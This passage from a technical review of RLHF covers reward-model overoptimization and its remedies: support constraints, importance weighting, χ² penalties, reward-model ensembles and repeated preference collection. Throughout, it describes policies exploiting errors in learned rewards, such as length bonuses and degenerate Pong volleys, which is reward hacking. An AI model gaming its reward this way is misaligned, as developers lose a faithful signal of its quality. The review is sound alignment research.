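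The implementation therefore treats a token as unsupported if its estimated probability is 0.0001 or less, and gives it a value of −15. The proofs still apply, because they work for any fixed division of tokens into allowed and forbidden that leaves at least one allowed token in every state. But "supported" now means likely enough according to a network, rather than appearing in the data. A harmless token can fall below the cutoff in places where many words would fit, such as the start of a person's name. For comparison, a uniform guess over a vocabulary of 50,000 gives each token a probability of 0.00002. In the sensitivity test, cutoffs from 0.000001 to 0.0001 worked, while training improved more slowly at 0.0000001 and 0.001.

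Dai and colleagues also tested whether unsupported tokens predict reward model errors. They collected responses from PPO training and paired each with the starting model's response to the same prompt. In the run they highlight, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs with supported responses and 58.10% of pairs with unsupported ones. The gap was smaller in the other two runs, at 71.56% against 62.25% and 74.81% against 59.01%.

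On average, the reward model's accuracy above chance was about three fifths lower on unsupported responses. This is direct evidence that token-level support helps predict where a reward model goes wrong, but missing support may not explain the whole gap. Unsupported responses became more common as PPO continued, so they include more responses that training had selected for their high scores. Longer responses are also more likely to contain an unsupported token. If one token in 1,000 falls below the cutoff, a 100-token response has a 10% chance of containing one, and a 500-token response has a 39% chance. PPO's responses grew to nearly the maximum length, so some of the errors may come from a learned preference for long answers.

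For the main training experiments, Dai and colleagues relabelled 30,000 UltraFeedback pairs with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. They trained reward models of three sizes on these labels, from 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and used them to train Alpaca-7B. BSPO's gold score kept rising with all three reward models and ended higher than any other method's. Most of the other methods overoptimized. When Dai and colleagues tried KL penalties of several strengths, the gold score began to fall at KL distances that BSPO passed without a decline.

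The test with GPT-4o gave the same order. The table shows how often each trained policy beat the starting model. The middle row uses the lowest score from several reward models.

| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| PPO with the lowest of several scores | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

In the gold-model setup, DPO beat standard PPO without a KL penalty in 62% of comparisons but beat BSPO in only 26%. Sampling new responses and scoring them with a reward model trained on old labels therefore worked better than training on fixed data only when a constraint stopped the policy from exploiting the reward model.

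These results support using a remedy from offline reinforcement learning, but they don't show which part of it matters. Unlike a KL penalty, BSPO takes its anchor from the labelled data and uses a cutoff instead of a gradual penalty. Applying the same cutoff to the reference model's probabilities would separate the two effects.

### Reweighting old labels

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) use importance weighting instead in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They refit the reward model to the original labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to generate.

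They argue that a reward model trained once can remain wrong for the current policy even with unlimited labels. Suppose summaries get better up to 60 words and worse beyond that, but the reward model can only fit a straight line to length. If the starting model nearly always writes 20 to 60 words, the best-fitting line slopes upward however many labels there are. Training then pushes the policy toward longer summaries, where the line should slope downward. Refitting the line to pairs of summaries that are 80 to 120 words long would reverse its slope.

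This is statistical inconsistency, meaning that more data doesn't bring the estimate closer to the one the policy needs. It occurs only if the reward model can't express the true reward, as Ackermann and colleagues assume. If the reward model could express the bend in the curve and the starting model sometimes wrote longer summaries, the reward model would learn the bend from unlimited labels without any reweighting. With few labels, even a flexible reward model can be wrong, because the data contains almost no long summaries to learn from or reweight.

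If the reference model wrote both responses, each pair's weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}.$$

Averaging the Bradley-Terry loss with these weights gives the loss the reward model would have on pairs from the current policy, without new samples or labels. Unlike in most offline problems, developers can compute the weights exactly, but only if they have the source model. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this requirement as a limitation.

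Long responses make the exact weights unusable. If the policy makes every token only 1.05 times as probable as the reference model did, a 100-token response has a ratio of $1.05^{100}$, about 130, and a pair of such responses has a weight of about 17,000. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the reward model's excess loss grows in proportion to the largest weight, while its sampling term shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of pairs. The dataset would have to be about 300 million times larger to offset a maximum weight of 17,000 in that term.

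They therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power 0.001 and also apply a second kind of smoothing. The power alone reduces a weight of 17,000 to 1.01. This keeps a few pairs from dominating the dataset, but it also removes most of the correction the theory requires.

The full method works in stages of 100,000 training samples. After each stage, it retrains the reward model with the new weights, resets the value network and makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. The table compares win rates for three stages of this method with those for standard methods. A gold model judges the responses against the dataset's reference responses. The AlpacaFarm chat tests use shortened responses.

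| Task and policy | DPO | PPO or GRPO | Corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 43.7% | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 64.8% | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 70.3% | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1% | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, Pythia 1B | 12.4% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.6% | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The three-stage method's gains are large in summarization and about 3 points on AlpacaFarm. The summarization gain also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold model as both labeller and judge. In that setup, PPO won 57.0% of comparisons and the three-stage method won 70.4%.

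An ablation with the smallest Pythia model suggests that importance weighting was not the main cause of the improvement over PPO. PPO scored 59.6%, and resetting the value network raised this only to 60.0%. Changing the reference for the KL penalty while keeping the old reward model raised it to 67.5%. The full method scored 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Each version ran once, and the main experiment with this model had standard deviations of 2 to 3 points over three runs, so the difference between 67.5% and 68.6% could be due to chance.

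The exponent also made no clear difference. Without the second kind of smoothing, exponents of 0.001 and 0.01 both gave a win rate of 74.3%, and the two other values gave 70.0% and 72.2%. All four were above PPO's 64.4% in that comparison. If the correction came mainly from the weights, changing their strength tenfold would probably matter more. Retraining may instead help because a new reward model may not have all the accidental errors that the policy learned to exploit in the old one, as Bukharin and colleagues found when they compared several reward models on the same strange responses.

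Moving the reference also lets the policy move farther from its starting point, much as a smaller $\beta$ would. Ackermann and colleagues therefore tried weaker penalties in ordinary PPO. These improved the gold score but didn't match the full method, so a weaker penalty can't explain all of the gain. The results support training in stages with a moving reference much more clearly than they support importance weighting.

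### Importance weights inside DPO

Nguyen and colleagues weight each pair in the DPO loss by the same product of ratios to approximate DPO on samples from the current policy while training only on stored pairs. They cap the weight to stop a few pairs from dominating. In summarization, the best cap was about 2.7, so a pair with an exact weight of 17,000 would count only about 2.7 times as much as an ordinary pair.

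The weights mostly shrank during training because DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair. If each response becomes 100 times less probable, the pair's weight falls to 0.0001, and the pair has almost no further effect on the policy. Nguyen and colleagues describe the result as a form of early stopping. In summarization with $\beta = 0.01$, their policy stopped moving at a KL divergence of about 30 and avoided the decline seen with DPO.

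They also interpret the weights as a support constraint, because stored pairs provide no updates on responses outside the data. BSPO, by contrast, lowers the value of unsupported tokens that the policy samples. Weighted DPO never samples these tokens, so it can't directly lower their probabilities. It prevents further damage by turning off the training signal once the policy has moved away from the stored responses.

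### A penalty based on χ² divergence

Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is too weak because it uses the logarithm of the probability ratio. They propose a penalty based on χ² divergence, which uses the ratio itself. Apart from constants, the new objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, C_\pi, \qquad C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

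If a response becomes 100 times as probable as before, the ratio is 100 and its logarithm is 4.6. The difference can be far larger for long responses. The earlier policy that wrote one 100-token response a quarter of the time has a KL divergence of only 17, but its $C_\pi$ is about $8 \times 10^{28}$.

The ratio is also a better measure of how far a reward model can be trusted. Let $\hat r$ be the learned reward, $r$ the true reward and $\varepsilon$ the average squared error on the reference model's responses. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

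$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,|\hat r-r|\,\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|\hat r-r|\right] \le \sqrt{C_\pi\,\varepsilon}.$$

In the three-response example, $\varepsilon = 0.25$, and the best policy under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$ has $C_\pi = 36$. The bound on its average error is 3.01, and the actual error is 3.00. KL divergence is not directly connected to the error in this way, so Song and colleagues had to assume a separate limit on coverage.

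The table shows how the χ² penalty changes that example. The two penalties use different scales, so equal values of $\beta$ don't make them equally strong.

| Penalty | Share of the third response: unlabelled, wrongly scored 5 | Share of the third response: well labelled, correctly scored 3 |
|---|---|---|
| KL, $\beta = 1$ | 60% | 17% |
| χ², $\beta = 1$ | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| KL, $\beta = 0.1$ | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
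| χ², $\beta = 0.1$ | 26% | 16% |

Under the χ² penalty, a response's probability rises in proportion to its score instead of exponentially, so one large scoring error does less damage. Like the KL penalty, it doesn't account for whether a response has labels, so it limits a good response almost as much as an overrated one. Its protection therefore depends on the reference model having generated the labelled responses, which Huang and colleagues assume.

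χPO changes one line of DPO. It replaces $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the probability ratio between the policy and the reference model, and limits the difference between the resulting values for the two responses in a pair. Suppose the reference model writes only two responses, each half the time, and the labels imply that one is 2 points better. With $\beta = 1$, DPO raises the better response's probability to 88%, while χPO raises it only to 74%.

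Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for this algorithm that needs only single-policy coverage, whereas DPO and standard RLHF generally need all-policy coverage. Another proposal for making DPO pessimistic adds a supervised loss on the reference model's responses, but they show that it can fail to give this guarantee for realistic sets of policies. They also show that no algorithm can achieve the guarantee for arbitrary preferences that don't follow a reward score.

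Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) also argue for a χ² penalty, but from a different assumption. Instead of requiring a small average error, they assume that the learned and true rewards are correlated on the reference policy's behavior. For single responses, if both rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference model and their correlation is $\rho$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)(C_\pi-1)}\Big).$$

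With $\rho = 0.8$ and a learned reward that has risen by 2, the true reward must have risen by at least 1.75 if $C_\pi = 2$. If $C_\pi = 26$, the bound is −1.25, so the policy may have become worse. This argument allows for lasting flaws in the learned reward, such as a bonus for length, provided the correlation is still high. Huang and colleagues' argument concerns how much data a learner needs to reach a good policy. In both arguments, the safe distance depends on the average probability ratio, and both assume that the evidence about the reward comes from the reference model.

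Nguyen and colleagues' experiments partly support the theory. In their summarization test with weak regularization, χPO was the only earlier method that avoided overoptimization. The performance of DPO with an added supervised loss still declined. Results on chat tests were mixed.

| Method | Anthropic helpful and harmless, GPT-4 win rate | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1% | 5.8% | 5.39 |
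| DPO with a supervised loss | 66.5% | 5.8% | 5.29 |
| χPO | 67.2% | 6.9% | 5.09 |
| DPO with capped weights | 74.0% | 6.3% | 5.44 |

χPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is only about 1 point, and sampling error could account for that with 805 prompts. It did worse than DPO on the other two tests. The runs behind this table used a single value of $\beta$, 0.05, for one pass through the data, so they may have ended before DPO had much chance to overoptimize. A penalty that prevents collapse needn't improve a run that would have stopped in time.

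### Several reward models

Another form of pessimism trains several reward models and distrusts responses on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues studied this for RLHF in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). One version uses the lowest score. Another subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average:

$$r_{\mathrm{low}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\mathrm{var}} = \bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

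Suppose four reward models score a worthless response at 5, 0, 1 and 0. The lowest score is 0, the average is 1.5 and the variance is 4.25. Subtracting $\lambda = 0.5$ times the variance from the average gives an adjusted score of −0.63. If all four models score the response at 5, the variance is zero, so the lowest score and the adjusted score are both 5 and neither corrects the error.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reported in 2023 that reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking. Dai and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to errors that the reward models share. In their own comparison, they trained four reward models that differed only in random seed. Both ensemble methods performed worse than BSPO, and the one with the variance penalty produced responses that grew to nearly the maximum length.

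Ensembles therefore work better against accidental errors on unfamiliar text than against systematic errors, such as the bonus for length, which all the members can learn from the same labels. In the test with GPT-4o, the version that used the lowest score avoided most of PPO's decline but improved little on the starting model.

Lowering uncertain scores also discourages good responses that the reward models haven't learned to score accurately. This tradeoff is reasonable when the labels are fixed. Methods that collect new labels can instead select responses with uncertain scores and have people rate them.

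### When a program computes the reward

In training on mathematics and programming, a program that checks the result often replaces the reward model. This is a useful contrast with RLHF because the policy still samples new responses and can still move far from its reference model, but the reward doesn't come from a network trained to predict human preferences.

Developers of reasoning models often dropped the KL penalty when training with checkable rewards, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training. His example is a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained with GRPO for about a million responses with no KL penalty ($\beta = 0$). Its reward climbed while its KL divergence from the reference model rose and then fluctuated, which Lambert considers healthy. He says the penalty matters less here because checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward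 models are.

This suggests that the penalty in RLHF is mainly meant to limit the damage from errors in the learned reward. The Bayesian interpretation, in which the penalty is useful even with a perfect reward, doesn't explain why developers could drop it.

The contrast isn't a controlled experiment, since the tasks differ as well as the rewards. Even without a penalty, training on a policy's own samples tends to reach solutions close in KL divergence to the original model, according to *RL's Razor* (2026), which Lambert cites. The penalty can also affect stability. When Lambert and his collaborators trained an agent that works in a computer terminal, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they chose $\beta = 0$ for the final version.

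Regularization has since returned in another form in the training of agents that use tools. The new methods limit how far the policy being trained drifts from the policy that generated the training samples, not from the original reference model. DPPO, for example, leaves a token out of the update when the two policies' probabilities for it differ too much. According to Lambert, the developers of the GLM-5 and Kimi models use related rules and have removed the penalty for distance from a reference model.

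These limits address a mismatch that arises during training, when the sampled actions come from a somewhat different policy than the one being updated. The policy can change before an agent finishes a task, which may take more than 20 turns. The software that generates text can also compute slightly different probabilities from the software that updates the model. In Lambert's terminal-agent experiments, instability was absent below 5 turns and increased after 10. Offline reinforcement learning has a similar mismatch, but here developers can replace the sampled actions with fresh ones at any time.

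A limit on drift from the sampling policy therefore doesn't replace the KL penalty in RLHF. If the current policy writes a worthless response that the reward model scores highly, the sampling and training policies are identical, so the limit has no effect and the update still makes the response more likely.

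## Studies that collect new preferences during training

The most direct way to correct a reward model that overrates a worthless response is to have someone judge that response. Offline reinforcement learning by definition allows no new data, but many RLHF projects have kept collecting labels during training.

### Early records of collection

RLHF began with preferences collected throughout training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on comparisons of short video clips, and requested new comparisons as the agents' behavior changed. In an ablation that collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the results were poor because the reward model captured only part of the task and the agents maximized that part. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score,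 which led to extremely long, repetitive volleys.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) compared collecting all labels before training with collecting more during it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They needed labels on the current policy's responses to get their best results in summarization. But fully continuous collection complicated their software and made it harder to debug training and check the labellers' work. They recommended a compromise in which people judge one large batch, the policy trains on it, and people then judge a batch from the new policy.

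Larger projects adopted this compromise. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) describes updating reward models and policies about once a week. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains that the aim was to correct reward models that were unreliable for high-scoring responses, where labels were scarce. Bai and colleagues also found that, with the dataset size held fixed, policies did better when part of the data came from later rounds, so having more labels can't explain the whole gain.

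*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and used them to develop five successive versions of its chat model. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on responses from a new policy, so they collected labels on the latest model's responses before each round. The five versions aren't a controlled experiment, because the amount of data and the training method also changed between them.

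### Four collection schemes at Google DeepMind

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind compared four schemes under similar conditions. They trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. They simulated the labels using a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. The reward model scored both responses, and the preferred one was drawn at random according to the Bradley-Terry probability given by the scores, so even a clearly better response sometimes lost.

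| Scheme | Writer of the labelled responses | When the models learn from the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all labels have arrived |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Both models retrain from the start each time, on all labels so far |
| Online | The current policy | Both models change slightly after every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The current policy, with labels only for the most uncertain pair | As in the online scheme |

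The offline scheme also samples new responses when it trains the policy, but it relies on old labels. The comparison therefore measures what new labels add to standard RLHF.

In the online scheme, the policy generates 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and the simulated rater compares two chosen at random for each prompt. The policy then trains on those pairs and on the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest. Before the next labels arrive, it also trains on a second set of 64 prompts, for which the reward model supplies all the scores, so half the prompts in each step have no new label.

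For a response $y$ paired with $y'$, the update to the policy is proportional to

$$\big(p(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\big)\,\nabla \log \pi(y\mid x),$$

where $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the chance that $y$ wins. Without $\epsilon$, a response with a 90% chance of winning gets a weight of +0.4 and its rival gets −0.4. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, to pick a value for illustration, the weights become +0.45 and −0.35. Asghari and colleagues call this small addition an affirmative nudge. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. A lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint avoided the collapse but gave a lower win rate, whereas the nudge avoided it without that cost.

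Such a small change may help because of how the policy samples. At each position, the policy samples from only its five most probable tokens, so adding a constant to every weight shifts probability toward those tokens and away from unlikely ones. If responses came from the policy's full distribution, the constant would have no effect on average.

The information-directed scheme adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting weights. Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs, and the simulated rater judges the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. One prompt asked whether a comment about water in vegetables was positive or negative. The predictions varied least on the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", where a label would have been nearly useless, and most on "positive" and "Neutral."

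The choice of which two of the 16 responses to label can matter a great deal for rare kinds of response. Suppose the policy generates one kind once in 1,000 attempts. Over 20,000 prompts, a random choice of two responses would include that kind for about 40 prompts. The full set of 16 would include it for about 320, so a scheme that always selected it would collect eight times as many labels on it. The scheme still can't collect labels on responses that the policy never generates.

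With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed scheme matched the win rate that the offline scheme reached with 200,000. Periodic and online collection also did much better than offline collection, so choosing uncertain pairs accounts for only part of the gain. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from new labels, without a reward model, which did somewhat better than the offline scheme but much worse than the online one. New labels and a reward model that generalizes from them seem to help together, which fits the earlier finding that explicit reward models contribute to the gains from new samples alone.

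The paper measured a tenfold reduction in labels, but its best-known figure, a 1,000-fold reduction, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each scheme's win rates and extended both curves until the new method had a million labels and the offline scheme had a billion. The offline curve then covers 5,000 times as many labels as the data used to fit it, and the 1,000-fold forecast depends on the shape of the curves.

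The result also has limits. The same simulator provided the labels and was used to evaluate the final policies, so a policy that exploited the simulator's flaws would have won more often. The simulator is a single reward model, so it doesn't reproduce the differences between real labellers. The paper also doesn't give enough detail for others to reproduce the algorithms. Still, all four schemes used the same simulator, so the comparison is good evidence that labels on the current model's responses are more useful than labels on the starting model's.

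### What repeated rounds leave uncorrected

Asghari and colleagues measured how quickly policies improve, but not how far the learned reward drifts from the simulated preferences. Wolf and colleagues studied this drift over four rounds of RLHF, using a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the answers, and PPO optimized a policy against the retrained reward model for 6,000 steps. The KL penalty was very weak ($\beta = 0.0001$), so it did little to prevent overoptimization.

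In the first round, the gold score fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200. By the fourth round, policies that started again from the supervised model kept a positive gold score even at divergences that large, and the gap between learned and gold scores had narrowed.

Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. This was partly because the pooled dataset was larger, with four times as many labels by the fourth round as in the first. But policies also avoided the collapse when the reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 labels, the same number as in the first round. That improvement over the first round must come from the choice of responses that the gold model, standing in for people, judged. A mixed sample of the same size from all rounds did only slightly better than the latest labels alone.

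Combining the reward models from successive rounds worked less well than combining the data. With the smaller reward models, averaging their scores or weights gave no clear gain over using the newest model. By the fourth round, averaging the larger models' scores or taking the lowest score gave results close to those from pooled data.

Restarting each round from the supervised model was the most reliable way to initialize the policy. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, with average gold scores at or below zero in the third and fourth. Their outputs had also become less varied, which limited what later training could learn from. Policies that started from a blend of the previous policy's weights and its starting weights improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

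These failures occurred even though each new reward model was trained on labels for the faulty policy's own responses. Correcting a score does not necessarily undo the behavior that the score produced. In the earlier calculation with a moving reference model, the overrated response also stayed common after new labels had corrected its score.

Gains flattened after three rounds, and every design still showed a small amount of overoptimization in the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, because an average can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence.

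More rounds of preference collection may not produce a stable reward model, meaning one that stays the same when retrained on responses from the policy it produced. Known results guarantee that retraining moves steadily toward a stable reward model only if a small change in the reward model causes a small change in the policy's responses. Wolf and colleagues point out that RLHF generally doesn't meet this condition.

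### How each update improves the next batch

Training a policy on its own labelled responses changes which responses people will judge next. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) built a theory around this effect in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They analyzed a simple form of DPO that, in each round, samples pairs of responses from the current policy, has them labelled, and minimizes the ordinary DPO loss with the original reference model.

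Suppose the best policy would use formal and informal openings equally often, while the starting model uses an informal opening only 1% of the time. Of 1,000 pairs from the starting model, only about 20 contain one opening of each kind, and only those pairs provide information about which is better. If the first update raises the rate of informal openings to 10%, the next 1,000 pairs contain about 180 such comparisons, so the same number of labels provides nine times as much information about this choice.

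The theory measures coverage by how much the responses vary. For every feature of a response, it compares the variance under the best policy with the variance under the policy that wrote the data, and takes the largest ratio. In the example, the ratio is 0.25/0.0099, about 25, before the first update and 0.25/0.09, about 2.8, after it. Let $C(r)$ be the worst such ratio for any policy whose parameters lie within a distance $r$ of the best policy's. If the policy is within $r_k$ before an update with $n$ labels, then with high probability it is afterwards within

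$$r_{k+1} \approx \sqrt{\frac{c\,C(r_k)}{n}},$$

where $c$ collects constants and logarithms. A smaller distance gives better coverage, and better coverage gives a smaller distance after the next update.

In general, $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$. The table uses this limit with a starting distance of 3 and $c/n = 0.01$. One column shows the distance when each batch comes from the latest policy and the update uses only that batch. The other shows the distance when the same number of labels are pooled, all on the starting model's responses.

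| Batches of labels | Responses from the latest policy | Responses from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.90 |

Reaching 0.11 with responses from the starting model would take about 315 batches instead of five. In general, to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy from a distance of $R$, a learner with a fixed source of responses needs on the order of $C(R)/\varepsilon^2$ labels. The on-policy learner needs on the order of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C(R)\log(R/\varepsilon)$, whichever is larger. Kim and colleagues prove that the first limit applies to any method confined to the starting model's responses, not just DPO. If another model wrote the stored responses, the limit depends on that model's coverage instead.

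The improvement depends on a large enough batch. With a quarter as many labels per batch, the formula gives a distance of 4.0 after the first update, up from 3 at the start, so it no longer guarantees progress. On-policy collection also doesn't avoid the problem of poor coverage at the start. The first batch has to come from the starting model, so either kind of learner needs roughly $C(R)$ labels to begin improving.

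The other conditions also appear in the coverage results for fixed data. Preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model, the network must be able to express the best policy, and that policy's log-probabilities relative to the reference model must be linear in known features. The best policy's responses must also vary along every feature. The labeller must report the true preferences, since repeated updates would otherwise move the policy toward the labeller's mistakes.

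Kim and colleagues also propose drawing half the responses from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, calculated before training, that spreads widely over the features. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of labels needed no longer depends on how well the starting model covers the best policy. However, the calculation covers every prompt, and the number of possible text responses is enormous.

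In the experiments, fixed reward models labeled the new responses, so the experiments tested the effect of new samples without new human judgments. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 32.0% on AlpacaEval 2 before training. With on-policy DPO, it scored 39.8% after one round, 43.2% after two and 45.4% after three, compared with 41.3% after three passes of ordinary DPO. On summaries of Reddit posts, DPO on the first round's pairs stopped improving after one pass and then got worse, while the on-policy version kept improving over five rounds. These results fit the theory, but they also fit other explanations for the benefit of fresh samples.

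### Why the advice on uncertainty reverses

Pessimistic methods lower the score of a response whose reward is uncertain, because they can't collect a new label to correct the estimate. If new preferences can be collected during training, uncertainty is a reason to try the response, since labelers can then compare it with others and improve the estimate.

In the earlier example, four reward models disagree about a worthless response, which one of them scores at 5. A pessimistic policy avoids the response. A learner that can collect labels would do better to generate it once and have someone compare it with another answer, because training on that label would lower the score of 5. The pessimistic policy would have avoided the response even if it were excellent, so nobody would have discovered its quality.

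Mistakes of this kind do little damage in RLHF, because reading a bad answer does not harm a paid labeller. This argument is weaker when the people judging the responses are also users who rely on them.

One method uses the same mathematical term for both situations and changes only its sign. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, define the value of a policy under a reward function $r$, relative to a baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$. Without their separate correction for length, it is

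$$V(\pi,r) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

If $\mathcal{L}(r)$ is the loss on the labelled pairs, the method chooses the reward function that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(r) + \eta\max_\pi V(\pi,r) \quad\text{(fixed data)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(r) - \eta\max_\pi V(\pi,r) \quad\text{(new labels)},$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the term. Suppose two reward functions fit the labels equally well but give an unlabelled response scores of 0 and 3. The plus sign favors the function that promises less, so the policy leaves the response alone. The minus sign favors the one that promises more, so the policy writes the response and the next label shows whether the promise was justified.

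In the DPO version, the term becomes an average of $\log\pi$ over the baseline's responses. With fixed data, the baseline is the set of chosen responses, and training raises their probability. This is the same added supervised loss that earlier tests found insufficient to prevent overoptimization. When new labels are collected, the baseline is instead the reference model, and training lowers the probability of its typical responses so that others become more likely.

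Chen and colleagues prove that, with either fixed data or new labels, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels. The guarantee for fixed data requires the stored pairs to cover the best policy's responses, while the guarantee for new labels requires only that some policy exists that would cover everything the candidate policies might write, even if no such data exists yet.

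The practical evidence for pessimism is weak. In a test on 7,000 stored pairs, pessimism alone scored 5.5% against GPT-4, compared with 6.3% for plain DPO and 4.9% for the starting model. The full method, which also corrects for mislabelled pairs and for length, scored 7.6%. Differences of about a point could easily be chance at this scale.

### Bonuses that fail to explore

Adding an optimistic bonus to reward-model training doesn't guarantee exploration. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) analyzes earlier methods whose bonus favors reward models with a high value of $\max_\pi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$. It proves that under the usual KL penalty such a bonus leaves the resulting policies unchanged.

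This happens because the overall level of the scores is arbitrary. The reward model can increase the bonus by raising every score for a prompt equally, which does not favor unfamiliar responses. Chen and colleagues' formula avoids this particular problem because subtracting the baseline's average reward cancels any shift shared by all responses.

Li and colleagues find that when several other penalties replace KL divergence, the bonus pushes the policy toward responses that the reference model already writes often, which is the opposite of exploration. Their own bonus adjusts the reward according to the reference model's probabilities, so that rarely sampled responses gain more. Training with this bonus generally outperformed repeated DPO without one, and the resulting policies sampled more responses that were improbable under the reference model.

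In practice, Li and colleagues use the reference model's probability to estimate how often training has already sampled a response. The same substitution causes problems for the KL penalty. After several rounds, a response can be improbable under the reference model yet have hundreds of labels, because later policies generated it often. A bonus based on the reference model would keep directing labels to that response.

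Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, base the bonus on the record of past comparisons instead. They are concerned with good responses that a policy abandons too early. A response that would win 70% of its comparisons has a 9% chance of losing the first two. If it does, the policy writes it less often, fewer people judge it, and the mistaken estimate can last for many rounds.

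Their method represents each pair by a vector $\psi$, the difference between the two responses' hidden representations in a frozen language model. It adds up past comparisons in a matrix $M = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s\psi_s^{\top}$, and the bonus grows with

$$b(\psi) = \sqrt{\psi^{\top} M^{-1}\psi}.$$

Suppose there are two features, $\lambda = 1$, and people have compared 99 pairs of responses that differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second. A new pair that differs by one unit in only the first feature has a bonus of $b = 0.1$, and a pair that differs by one unit in only the second has $b = 1$. Labeling three pairs of the second kind lowers their bonus to 0.5. The bonus shrinks as labels accumulate, regardless of which policy wrote the responses.

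Zhang and colleagues report consistent gains over earlier exploration methods. The bonus depends on whether hidden representations capture the differences that people care about. Measures of unfamiliarity have also been unreliable in tests of reward models, but an error in the measure is less harmful here than in a pessimistic method. If a familiar response is marked as new, the developers waste a label, whereas a pessimistic policy with the same error would avoid a good response for the rest of training.

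### Offline problems between collections

Between batches of labels, the reward model is based only on old labels, and the policy can exploit the reward model's errors as in standard RLHF. The time between batches therefore matters as much as collecting new labels at all. Wolf and colleagues trained their policies for 6,000 steps on each reward model, long enough for the policies to overoptimize in every round. In Asghari and colleagues' online scheme, new labels arrived after every 64 comparisons, before the policy could change much.

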